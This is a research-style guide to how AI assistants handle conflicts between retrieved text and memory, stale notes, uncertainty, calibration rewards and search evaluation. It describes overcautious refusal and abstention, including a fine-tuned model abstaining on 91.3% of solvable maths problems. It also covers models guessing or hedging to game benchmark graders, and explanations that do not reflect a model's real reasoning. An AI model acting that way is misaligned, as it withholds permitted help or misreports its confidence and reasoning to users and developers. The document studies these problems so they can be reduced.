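With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompt raised accuracy on the altered contexts from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on the original contexts from 84.9% to 67.2%. The model rejected more of the false text, but also more of the true text. On these figures, the prompt improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of contexts are false, far more than a good search engine should return.

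Oddly, the prompted model did better with altered text than with the original, which shouldn't happen if it weighs evidence well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the altered contexts often still contained evidence for the right answer and that the scoring may have credited hedged answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also generated the alterations itself. The exact break-even point is therefore uncertain, but the loss of nearly 18 points on true text is a strong reason not to use such a prompt for every question.

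A simpler instruction, to use the context unless it conflicts with established facts, scored 73.5% on altered text. The five steps did clearly better on swapped names and logical contradictions. On shifted dates, neither did measurably better than an ordinary prompt, so asking a model to check for conflicts does little to protect against outdated text.

Fine-tuning has the same problem. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work which found that training on many answers the model already knows makes it rely more on memory. To prevent this, the paper's training data consists mainly of passages that contradict the model's memory, with the passage's answer as the target. The model learns to follow the text, which is right when the text is the user's lease but wrong when it is a false web page. A developer who wants the model to resist false pages would train it on the same passages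 with the true answer as the target. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two situations, training on one set of examples undoes the training on the other.

Training examples should therefore include the clues that show which source to rely on, such as the wording of the request ("according to this document"), a page's date and publisher, and whether the fact is likely to change.

### Outdated pages

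A page that was once accurate is harder to reject than an invented one, since nothing in it looks wrong. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision overruled the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine that courts should defer to government agencies' interpretations of the law.

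Each case has a question, the current answer, the former answer and a dated document supporting each answer. The researchers first asked the question without a document, then added the outdated document and counted how often a right answer became wrong. When the prompt introduced the document neutrally, a Llama model changed 30% of its right answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the models were instructed to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. With this instruction, the rates for four open models across the four fields ranged from 17% to 91%, and larger models did not consistently have lower rates. GPT-5.5, which had answered nearly all the medical questions correctly on its own, abandoned 74 of 83 right answers after seeing one outdated document.

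The higher rates partly measure instruction-following, because the model was told to follow the document. They are still relevant, since a developer might well add that instruction to stop a model relying on stale memory. The neutral rates are a fairer measure of the model's own judgement, though they come from only 53 and 51 questions. The document in the neutral condition was also just one line giving a year and a recommendation. A full page might contain more clues to its age, or might be more persuasive.

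The models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use the text they were given, but they had trouble working out whether a document still applied. In a second experiment with 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the question and the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The advice was still in force on one date and had lapsed by the other. The models seldom changed their answers enough. But when the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

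A developer with a collection of documents should therefore store the period for which each one is valid as well as its publication date, and include that period in the context. A tax guide from 2019 may be out of date while a 1950s treaty is still in force. Web pages usually have no recorded end date, but the assistant can look for a later page on the same subject. Sorting results by both relevance and recency cut the share of right answers that turned wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated pages to the top.

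### Saved notes that go out of date

An assistant that keeps notes from earlier sessions gradually collects several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. A search for his current team matches the notes about both teams about equally well. On 468 test questions about facts that had changed, a common similarity search ranked an outdated note first 53% of the time.

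The similarity between two notes can't show whether the new one replaces the old one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found that, in a small set of labelled pairs, contradictions were slightly more similar to the original note than restatements were (0.81 against 0.80 on average). A contradiction can change less of a sentence than rewording does, as when a port number changes from 8000 to 8080.

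Sorting retrieved notes by date can reduce outdated answers, but it can also leave more questions unanswered. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) reports an October 2026 test with 130 questions about changed values in software. Ordinary retrieval produced outdated answers 36% of the time. Sorting everything by recency cut that to 0.8%, but the model then attempted only 72 questions, probably because recent notes on other subjects had crowded out the relevant one. It got about 66 right and 6 wrong, compared with 80 right and 50 wrong for ordinary retrieval. Sorting by recency is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times as bad as not answering. The test used one 7-billion-parameter model, and Yadav sells a competing memory system.

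Sorting only the notes that already match the question is safer. When Murshed took the two best matches and put the newer one first, the top note was current 92.5% of the time. But the old note was still in the context, and one of the two models that read these results answered less accurately than it had with the unsorted ones. Replacing the old note avoids this, provided the software recognises that both notes describe the same fact. That is easy when both give the person's full name and much harder when one gives only a surname or initials.

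An assistant that replaces old notes with newer ones can mistake an outdated statement for a new change. Suppose it records port 8000, later records 8080, and then opens an old file that mentions 8000. Either somebody has changed the port back or the file is out of date, and the sequence of values is the same in both cases. Yadav's memory system, which replaces old values, answered 98.5% of 130 questions correctly before it reread the old statements and 10.8% afterward. A rule against restoring replaced values brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but with that rule the system would miss a real change back to an earlier value. To handle both cases, a note has to record whether the assistant saw the change happen or only saw the value written somewhere.

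When personal notes conflict, the assistant can ask the user. If one note records that the user is vegetarian and a later one mentions a favourite steakhouse, a request for dinner ideas is a good time to check. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on conflicting notes. The models were better at recognising a conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user about it.

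### Telling the user where the answer came from

An answer should let the user see which statements come from a document, which come from memory, and whether the two disagree. An undisputed fact needs only a citation, or nothing if the assistant answered from memory. If a conflict could affect the user's decision, the assistant needs to include a sentence that gives both versions, names their sources and says which one it used. If the assistant filled in a missing step from memory, it must not cite the document for that step.

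Current models often don't tell the user when the context conflicts with their memory. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of answers mentioned it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned it noticeably more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so the user would never see a conflict mentioned only there.

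The researchers also embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the mistake, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks. Correcting the mistake is usually more helpful than refusing, as long as the answer points out the correction. Across all five models, the share of answers that mentioned a conflict fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the mistakes they were least likely to spot. Models also sometimes reported a conflict in documents that supported the right answer, so developers should test for false alarms too.

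A model's explanation of how it chose between sources may not give the real reason for its choice. Chen and colleagues inserted a false statement into the model's written comparison, saying that there was no conflict and that it would trust the context. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, so its answer depended on the written text, but the accuracy of three Claude models barely changed. A link and a date that users can check are more useful to them than a description of how the assistant weighed the evidence.

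### Training with four kinds of passage

A developer can teach these distinctions by pairing the same question with a correct, a false, an outdated and an irrelevant passage. Suppose the question is "Do US courts have to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law?" and repeated sampling has shown that the model knows about the 2024 decision.

| Passage | Ideal answer |
|---|---|
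| **Correct:** a 2025 legal guide explains that *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. | No. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. (The answer cites the guide.) |
| **False:** a blog post claims that the Court upheld *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. | No. The post has the result the wrong way round. As far as I know, the Court overruled *Chevron*, and you can check this in the published decision. |
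| **Outdated:** a 2019 textbook presents *Chevron* as the law. | Not any more. The textbook describes the rule as it stood in 2019, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. |
| **Irrelevant:** a web page explains how to comment on a proposed regulation. | No. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024. This is from my own knowledge, because the page doesn't cover the question. |

If the assistant has a search tool, it should ideally respond to the false or outdated passage by looking up the decision and then citing it. The training examples should also pair the outdated passage with a different question, "What rule does this textbook teach?" The right answer to that question is that courts must defer, with a note that the law has changed. Without such examples, the model may learn to correct every old document, including ones the user only wants summarised.

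The set also needs questions the model can't answer from memory. For these, the model should give the passage's answer when the passage is correct, and search again or abstain when it is irrelevant. The model can't recognise a false passage about a fact it never learned, so training it to reject such passages would teach it to reject text at random.

The same applies to events after the cutoff. Suppose a page from last month reports that Congress has restored the old rule. The model's memory of the 2024 decision doesn't contradict this, because the report concerns a later event. The assistant should look for a second source and attribute the claim to the page if it can't find one. If the false passages in training include invented recent events, the model may learn to dismiss real news, as ChatGPT did with reports of Maduro's capture.

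Researchers have tried several ways of training on such mixtures. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) has several models debate a question and records which answers were right or wrong and when a model changed its answer. Fine-tuning then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and samples some attempts that draw on memory and others that draw on the retrieved text, so the model can learn when relying on memory earns the reward.

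The proportions of the four kinds of passage affect the result, and nobody has established the best mixture. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* found that training results were highly sensitive to the balance between examples of answering and examples of abstaining. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models with some "I don't know" targets, the models often gave more right answers but still made up answers more often than they abstained. A developer can start with roughly the proportions that the assistant's own search tool returns, which will usually include many more correct and irrelevant passages than false ones. After each round of training, the developer should measure copying and overriding separately, because a single accuracy figure can stay the same while one error replaces the other.

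## Expressing uncertainty when no source suffices

If an assistant has searched well and weighed the results sensibly but still has no answer it can rely on, it should tell the user so. Models often guess instead, largely because their training and the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the paper, and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

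Some of these errors come from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but most tests discourage that. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A randomly guessed birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may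 score lower than a fair answer containing made-up details.

Developers choose between models partly on their accuracy scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

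Training a model on human raters' preferences can also teach it to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### Stating the penalty for a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will treat mistakes. The instructions give a threshold t and ask the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

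p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points. A model that is 70% sure should abstain, because answering would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. A model that is 90% sure should answer, since it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5. The example penalties used earlier, 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for an abstention, give the same threshold of 0.8. At t = 0, wrong answers lose no points, as in ordinary exam marking.

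The 2026 paper tests how such instructions would affect a simple method of reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows the results under ordinary instructions, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
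| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score, even at a penalty of zero. At zero, however, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that improvement is less impressive than it looks.

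Telling the models the penalty for errors also helped without the check. When each error lost 1 point, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to stated thresholds

Even with better search, assistants will sometimes need to express uncertainty. OpenAI writes in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer however well a model searches. When a search fails, right-or-wrong grading also gives the model the same reason to guess as a model without a search tool.

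Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and this objection is harder to answer. A developer can put one in the system prompt, but a single conversation may move from pub quiz questions to a child's medicine. The assistant then has to judge how much a mistake would matter, and a test with a stated penalty doesn't measure that ability.

The three outcomes are also crude, because a date that is off by a day counts the same as one off by a century. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that three outcomes at least leave room for "I don't know", and that a stated threshold allows objective marking even if its value is arbitrary.

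The claim that leaderboards cause guessing rests mostly on an argument about incentives. The SimpleQA experiment shows which scoring rule would favour a cautious model, but nobody has shown that changing the rule would change what developers build. Some developers already report more than accuracy; Anthropic, for example, reports a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

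### Three-way rewards in training

Developers can build the same penalty into reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score. It trains with GRPO, which compares each attempt at a question with the average score of a group of attempts. When wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, an abstention scores above average, and training makes abstaining more likely. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, training makes abstaining less likely.

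The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved text in the context.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating three measures when reading such results: the share of questions a model answers, the error rate among those answers, and the error rate across all questions. With the three-way reward, the model answered 76% of the questions and was wrong on 19.4% of all questions, or about 26% of those it answered. The 26% figure is the relevant one for a user who has received an answer.

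With the three-way reward, the model gave about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions than with the right-or-wrong reward, and 20 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade-off for almost any assistant. But a penalty of 1 trains a model to abstain only when its chance of being right is below 50%. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, as at t = 0.8, the three-way model scores 56.6 − 4 × 19.4 = −21 per 100 questions, while a model that abstained on every question would score 0.

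Raising the reward for abstaining raises the confidence a model needs before it should answer. With a reward of 0.5, it should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. When Wei and colleagues used this reward, their model answered 15.8% of questions wrong and abstained on 33.7%. They preferred a reward of 0, which did better on their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because that measure values the three outcomes exactly as the preferred reward does. If an abstention also counts for half a point in the final score, the reward of 0.5 scores higher, by about 51.6 to 49.2.

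They also tried adding labels for questions that the model had failed in all 256 samples before training. This lowered the main CRAG score with the three-way reward from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

### Why squared error rewards honest confidence

A three-way reward trains the model for one threshold. A developer who wants to use the same model in a quiz game and a pharmacy could instead train it to state its confidence, then set each product's threshold in software.

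Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is:

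p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

The model's average reward is p² − (p − q)², where p is the probability that its answer is right and q is the confidence it states. For a given answer, the reward is highest when q equals p. A model that is 70% likely to be right averages 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

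Squaring the penalty removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and c, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

Another standard penalty uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. It also favours honest confidence, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. An honest answer with p = 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer scores 0.25 on average and the absurd one still scores 0.

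Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They supplied paragraphs with each question but removed one or both of the relevant ones from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. Training with RLCR gave an accuracy of 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from a right-or-wrong reward, but a calibration error of 0.03 instead of 0.37. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain would have an error of 0.37.

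On six other test sets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the right-or-wrong reward and 0.40 for the model before training. That is a clear improvement, but an error of 0.21 is still too large for a product that relies on a precise confidence threshold. A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to abstain. RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, which is only moderately good.

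### From thresholds to confidence

Training a model to follow a stated threshold is closely related to training it to state its confidence. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine applying every threshold t from 0 to 1 to the same answer, with the model abstaining whenever its stated confidence q is below t. To keep the penalties from becoming infinite near t = 1, they rescale the scores to +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. The average score over all thresholds is 2qc − q², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is exactly the RLCR reward.

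They first tried training a model on thresholds stated in the prompt. In preliminary runs, its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when told that mistakes carried no penalty. Training a model to state its confidence worked better. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it could answer far fewer of the questions. A small model can therefore learn to identify many of the questions it can't answer.

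Researchers developed both approaches further in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for adjusting a model's confidence target without a separate decision system. If the result holds up, the failure Wu and colleagues saw came from their training setup, not from stated thresholds in general. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a developer can weight some thresholds more heavily than others without rewarding the model for misstating its confidence. A developer of a medical assistant could, for example, put most of the weight on thresholds above 0.9.

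*CalibraRL* (2026) applies the idea to models that read retrieved text. Before training, its model had a calibration error of 0.318 and gave many wrong answers with more than 80% confidence. It also sometimes said "I don't know" to questions it got right in most other attempts. The method therefore penalises confidence that doesn't match accuracy, and adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how well the model does on each question.

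All these rewards depend on answer keys that go out of date, so good calibration on old test questions is weak evidence that a model's confidence is justified today.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Search gives a model more chances to find an answer, but also more material for inventing one when none exists. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. The unanswerable questions asked about something nobody knows yet (who won the 2030 football World Cup), contained a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The researchers matched them with similar answerable questions, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

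With a Wikipedia search tool, mean accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting values.

Much of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight went from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. (The nine individual rates without search average 53.6%, a little below the published mean.) The harm from search is therefore probably real but small for most of these models. A larger problem is that they failed on about half of the unanswerable questions even without search. On ambiguous questions, they abstained or asked for clarification only 27.7% of the time.

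To include the cost of searching, Xie and colleagues define tokens per correctness:

TPC = total of (g + 0.25x + 500s) over all questions / number of questions handled correctly

Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. An abstention counts as correct if the question is unanswerable. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice for each of ten questions. The total for each question is 200 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,200. If the model handles six of them correctly, its TPC is 22,000/6, or about 3,667.

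Search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765. A developer who only minimised TPC would remove the search tool and lose 13 points of accuracy, so TPC is best for comparing systems that are about equally accurate. It is also useful for deciding when to stop searching. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more, its accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, but its abstention rate kept falling and its TPC kept rising.

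The retrieved pages help explain why. Xie and colleagues had a model classify them by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that there was none. Six models abstained correctly 16% to 20% of the time when a search returned only pages that seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when it returned only pages indicating there was none. A statement that historians have found no record gives the model a reason to stop. Without one, the model can't easily distinguish a question that has no answer from a search that used the wrong words, so it searches again.

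Such pages are rare because people mostly write about what they know, and they made up only 13% to 22% of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions. Some of their apparent effect may also come from the questions, since a famous unsolved problem has many pages describing it as unsolved and a model may recognise it without them. When the researchers added ten artificial pages of this kind to the collection for every question, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, probably in part because the search engine ranked many of them too low to reach the models.

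Prompting worked better. Adding examples of good abstentions to the system prompt raised the rate to 63.4% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, adding the examples is worthwhile when more than about 12% of users' questions are unanswerable.

### What the user should hear

To decide what to do next, a user needs to know why the assistant has no firm answer. A user who hears "I don't know" may look elsewhere, which would probably be a waste of time if nobody knows. If a patient asks whether a herbal remedy interacts with a drug, mistaking "I found no reports of an interaction" for "There is no interaction" could harm their health.

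| Situation | What to tell the user |
|---|---|
| The assistant has no basis for an answer and no tool that could find one. | I don't know, and this is where you could look. |
| It knows an answer that may have changed since its training. | This was the answer on a given date, and it may have changed. |
| It searched and found nothing reliable. | This is what I looked for, and I found nothing I would trust. |
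| Good sources disagree. | These are the competing answers, who gives them and, if known, why they differ. |
| Nobody has the answer. | Nobody knows, for this reason. |
| The question has several meanings. | Here is the answer for each meaning, or a short question about which one you want. |
| The question assumes something false. | That assumption is wrong, and this is the answer to what you probably wanted to know. |

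An assistant that doesn't know today's date can't tell whether the 2030 World Cup is still to come or took place after its training ended, so it can't tell whether the winner is yet to be decided or may already be widely known. The answer "nobody knows" can also be out of date, because someone may have solved an open problem since the training cutoff. An assistant with a search tool should search before giving that answer.

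The following answers to three questions show the difference wording makes. In the first, the assistant has no search tool and its knowledge ends in May 2026. In the second, it has searched for a small local museum.

| Question | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Louvre open on Tuesdays? | I'm an AI and don't have access to real-time information. Please consult official sources. | As of May 2026, the Louvre was closed on Tuesdays. Check its website before you go, in case that has changed. |
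| When did our village museum open? | It opened in 1974. | I couldn't find a reliable date. The museum's website doesn't give one, and the only date I found, 1974, is in an unsigned blog post. The museum itself should know. |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Your question is ambiguous. Please clarify which Georgia you mean. | Tbilisi, if you mean the country. The capital of the US state is Atlanta. |

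The bad answer about the Louvre leaves out useful information, and the one about the museum doesn't show how weak the evidence is. The request for clarification about Georgia would count as a correct abstention in the test by Xie and colleagues, but it makes the user write a second message for something the assistant could settle in two sentences. Asking is better when the question has many possible meanings or each would need a long answer.

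The three-way reward gives every kind of abstention the same score, so it can't teach these distinctions. Developers can teach them through example answers and then have a grader check whether the stated reason for abstaining is true. Some reasons are easy to check. For example, if the assistant says it searched, the record of its tool calls should contain a search.

### The cost of hedging everything

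An assistant should attach a warning to the particular claim that is uncertain, rather than to every answer, and leave it off when it would not change what the user does. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, a careful user has to check every answer to find the 10 mistakes, and most users will soon stop reading the warnings. If only 20 answers carry one and these include 8 of the mistakes, the user can find those 8 by checking 20 answers.

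Training can also make a model far too cautious. Wei and colleagues tested a Llama model that correctly answered 83.0% of a set of school maths problems before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with one method, it abstained on 91.3% of them.

Graders sometimes encourage hedging by accident. Suppose a grader counts "It may be Lyon, but I'm not sure" as a right answer when Lyon is correct and as an abstention when it isn't. Hedging then earns full points for a right answer and avoids the penalty for a wrong one, so the model will learn to hedge every time. To prevent this, the grader has to treat a hedged answer the same way in both cases, either as an answer or as an abstention. If the model states a confidence, the squared-error reward avoids the problem, because too little confidence in a right answer also lowers the score.

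A less specific answer is often better than a warning. Kalai and colleagues contrast the guess "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and point out that nobody would naturally say "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A model may be unable to give the year a university opened but still assign 95% probability to the decade. Answering "In the 1880s" is then honest and useful, and may be all the user needs.

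## Testing whether the assistant picks the right source

An assistant can give the right answer from the wrong source. If it names a country's prime minister from memory, it may be right today but will be wrong once someone else takes office. A score that only counts right answers can't detect this problem. Developers therefore have to record what the assistant did as well as what it answered, and test how it behaves when its tools work, fail or return misleading information.

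### Four runs of the same questions

In a simple test, the developer asks the assistant each question four times, in separate conversations. The first run, without tools, measures what the assistant can recall and whether it abstains when it can't. The second adds a working search tool and shows when the assistant chooses to search. In the third, every search returns an error or an empty page. In the fourth, a false or outdated page appears at the top of the results. Because the questions stay the same, differences between the runs come from the tools, apart from random variation between samples.

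The table shows good behaviour on four kinds of question.

| Question | No tools | Working search | Failing search | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the Battle of Hastings? | 1066 | 1066, without searching | 1066 | 1066, even if a page gives another year |
| Who is the prime minister of Japan? | The last name it knows, with a date | Searches and gives the current name | The last name it knows, with a date, and a note that the search failed | Checks the page's date and looks for a second source |
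| What is this article's DOI? | Abstains | Finds the article's record and copies the DOI | Abstains and says that the search failed | Checks the publisher's own record |
| What were Shakespeare's last words? | Nobody recorded them | The same, after one search at most | The same | The same, even if a page quotes some |

Like the training data, the test should include some changeable facts that have changed since the effective cutoff and some that haven't. Otherwise, an assistant could do well by assuming that every office has a new holder.

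A fifth run is worth the extra searches. In this run, the software searches for every question, whether or not the model calls the search tool. This measures q, the chance that the assistant answers correctly after a search. Without q, a developer can't tell whether the assistant should have searched or whether the search would have failed anyway.

Live search results change from day to day, which makes two versions of an assistant hard to compare. Developers can save a collection of pages and test both versions on it, then run a smaller check with live search before release.

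### Keeping the answer key current

For each changing fact, the answer key should hold the current answer, the date it took effect, the earlier answers with their dates, and a source for rechecking the fact. The earlier answers let the grader tell an outdated answer from a made-up one. Before each run, a script can look up the current answers in a dated source such as Wikidata. A person then needs to check only the changed answers and, because Wikidata can also be out of date, a random sample of the rest.

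Many public tests leave out facts that change, so their answer keys need little upkeep. The memory questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, are either fixed ("What is the capital of France?") or tied to a date ("Who was the US president in 1995?"). The original SimpleQA had a similar rule, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Because of this restriction, these tests can't detect stale answers.

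Questions can also become too easy, and known faults can disappear. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, that tested 20 newer models for 50 published traits of language models. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after publication. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed, but it is a good reason to repeat an old test before relying on its result. For example, the 20% rate of invented references that Linardon and colleagues found with GPT-4o may no longer apply to a current assistant.

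If the developer publishes the questions, a search tool may find the answer key. Keeping some questions private and blocking pages that contain the test both reduce this risk.

### Grading the choice apart from the answer

The record of tool calls shows whether the assistant searched. It needed to search if the fact may have changed, if the answer has to be exact, or if the model's solve rate without tools is below the threshold from the cost rule.

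Each response then gets one grade for the decision and another for the answer, which can be right, stale, wrong in some other way, or an abstention. An assistant that skips a necessary search but still answers correctly was lucky. If it does the search and answers wrongly, the likely cause is poor pages or poor reading, and more training on when to search won't fix either.

Automatic graders need testing too. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade the same answers ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the answers on which its grades disagreed most. The difficult ones included right answers with extra information, hedged answers and approximate numbers. For instance, a model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify three stars a minute, or 180 an hour, when the figure in the answer key was 200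 an hour.

Accepting a range of values instead of a single value for questions with numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, although the model had not changed. A two-point difference between assistants marked by different rules may therefore come from the rules alone, so developers should mark every version of an assistant with the same answer key and the same grader.

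### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a developer tests two assistants, both built on the same model, on 1,000 questions. From memory, the model answers 600 correctly, all about stable facts, and gets the other 400 wrong. Of those, 150 are about facts that changed after the training cutoff, 100 ask for exact quotations or identifiers, and 150 are about obscure facts. For simplicity, assume that a search leads to the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the question.

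| | Assistant A searched | Assistant A didn't | Assistant B searched | Assistant B didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search needed (400) | 390 | 10 | 340 | 60 |
| Search not needed (600) | 480 | 120 | 30 | 570 |

The under-searching rate is the share of necessary searches that an assistant skipped, which is 10/400 (2.5%) for A and 60/400 (15%) for B. The over-searching rate is the share of questions needing no search for which the assistant searched anyway, which is 480/600 (80%) for A and 30/600 (5%) for B. Some researchers instead divide unnecessary searches by all searches, which gives 55% for A and 8% for B, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

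Both assistants answer 903 questions correctly. A gets 783 right from its 870 searches (90%) and 120 right from memory. B gets 333 right from its 370 searches and 570 right from memory.

A and B each made 97 mistakes, but for different reasons. A made 87 of its mistakes after searching, and 48 of those were on questions it could have answered from memory. B made 60 of its mistakes by not searching. If the search engine were improved to be right 97% of the time, A would get about 964 questions right and B about 929. Teaching the assistants to make every necessary search would give B 54 more right answers but A only 9 more.

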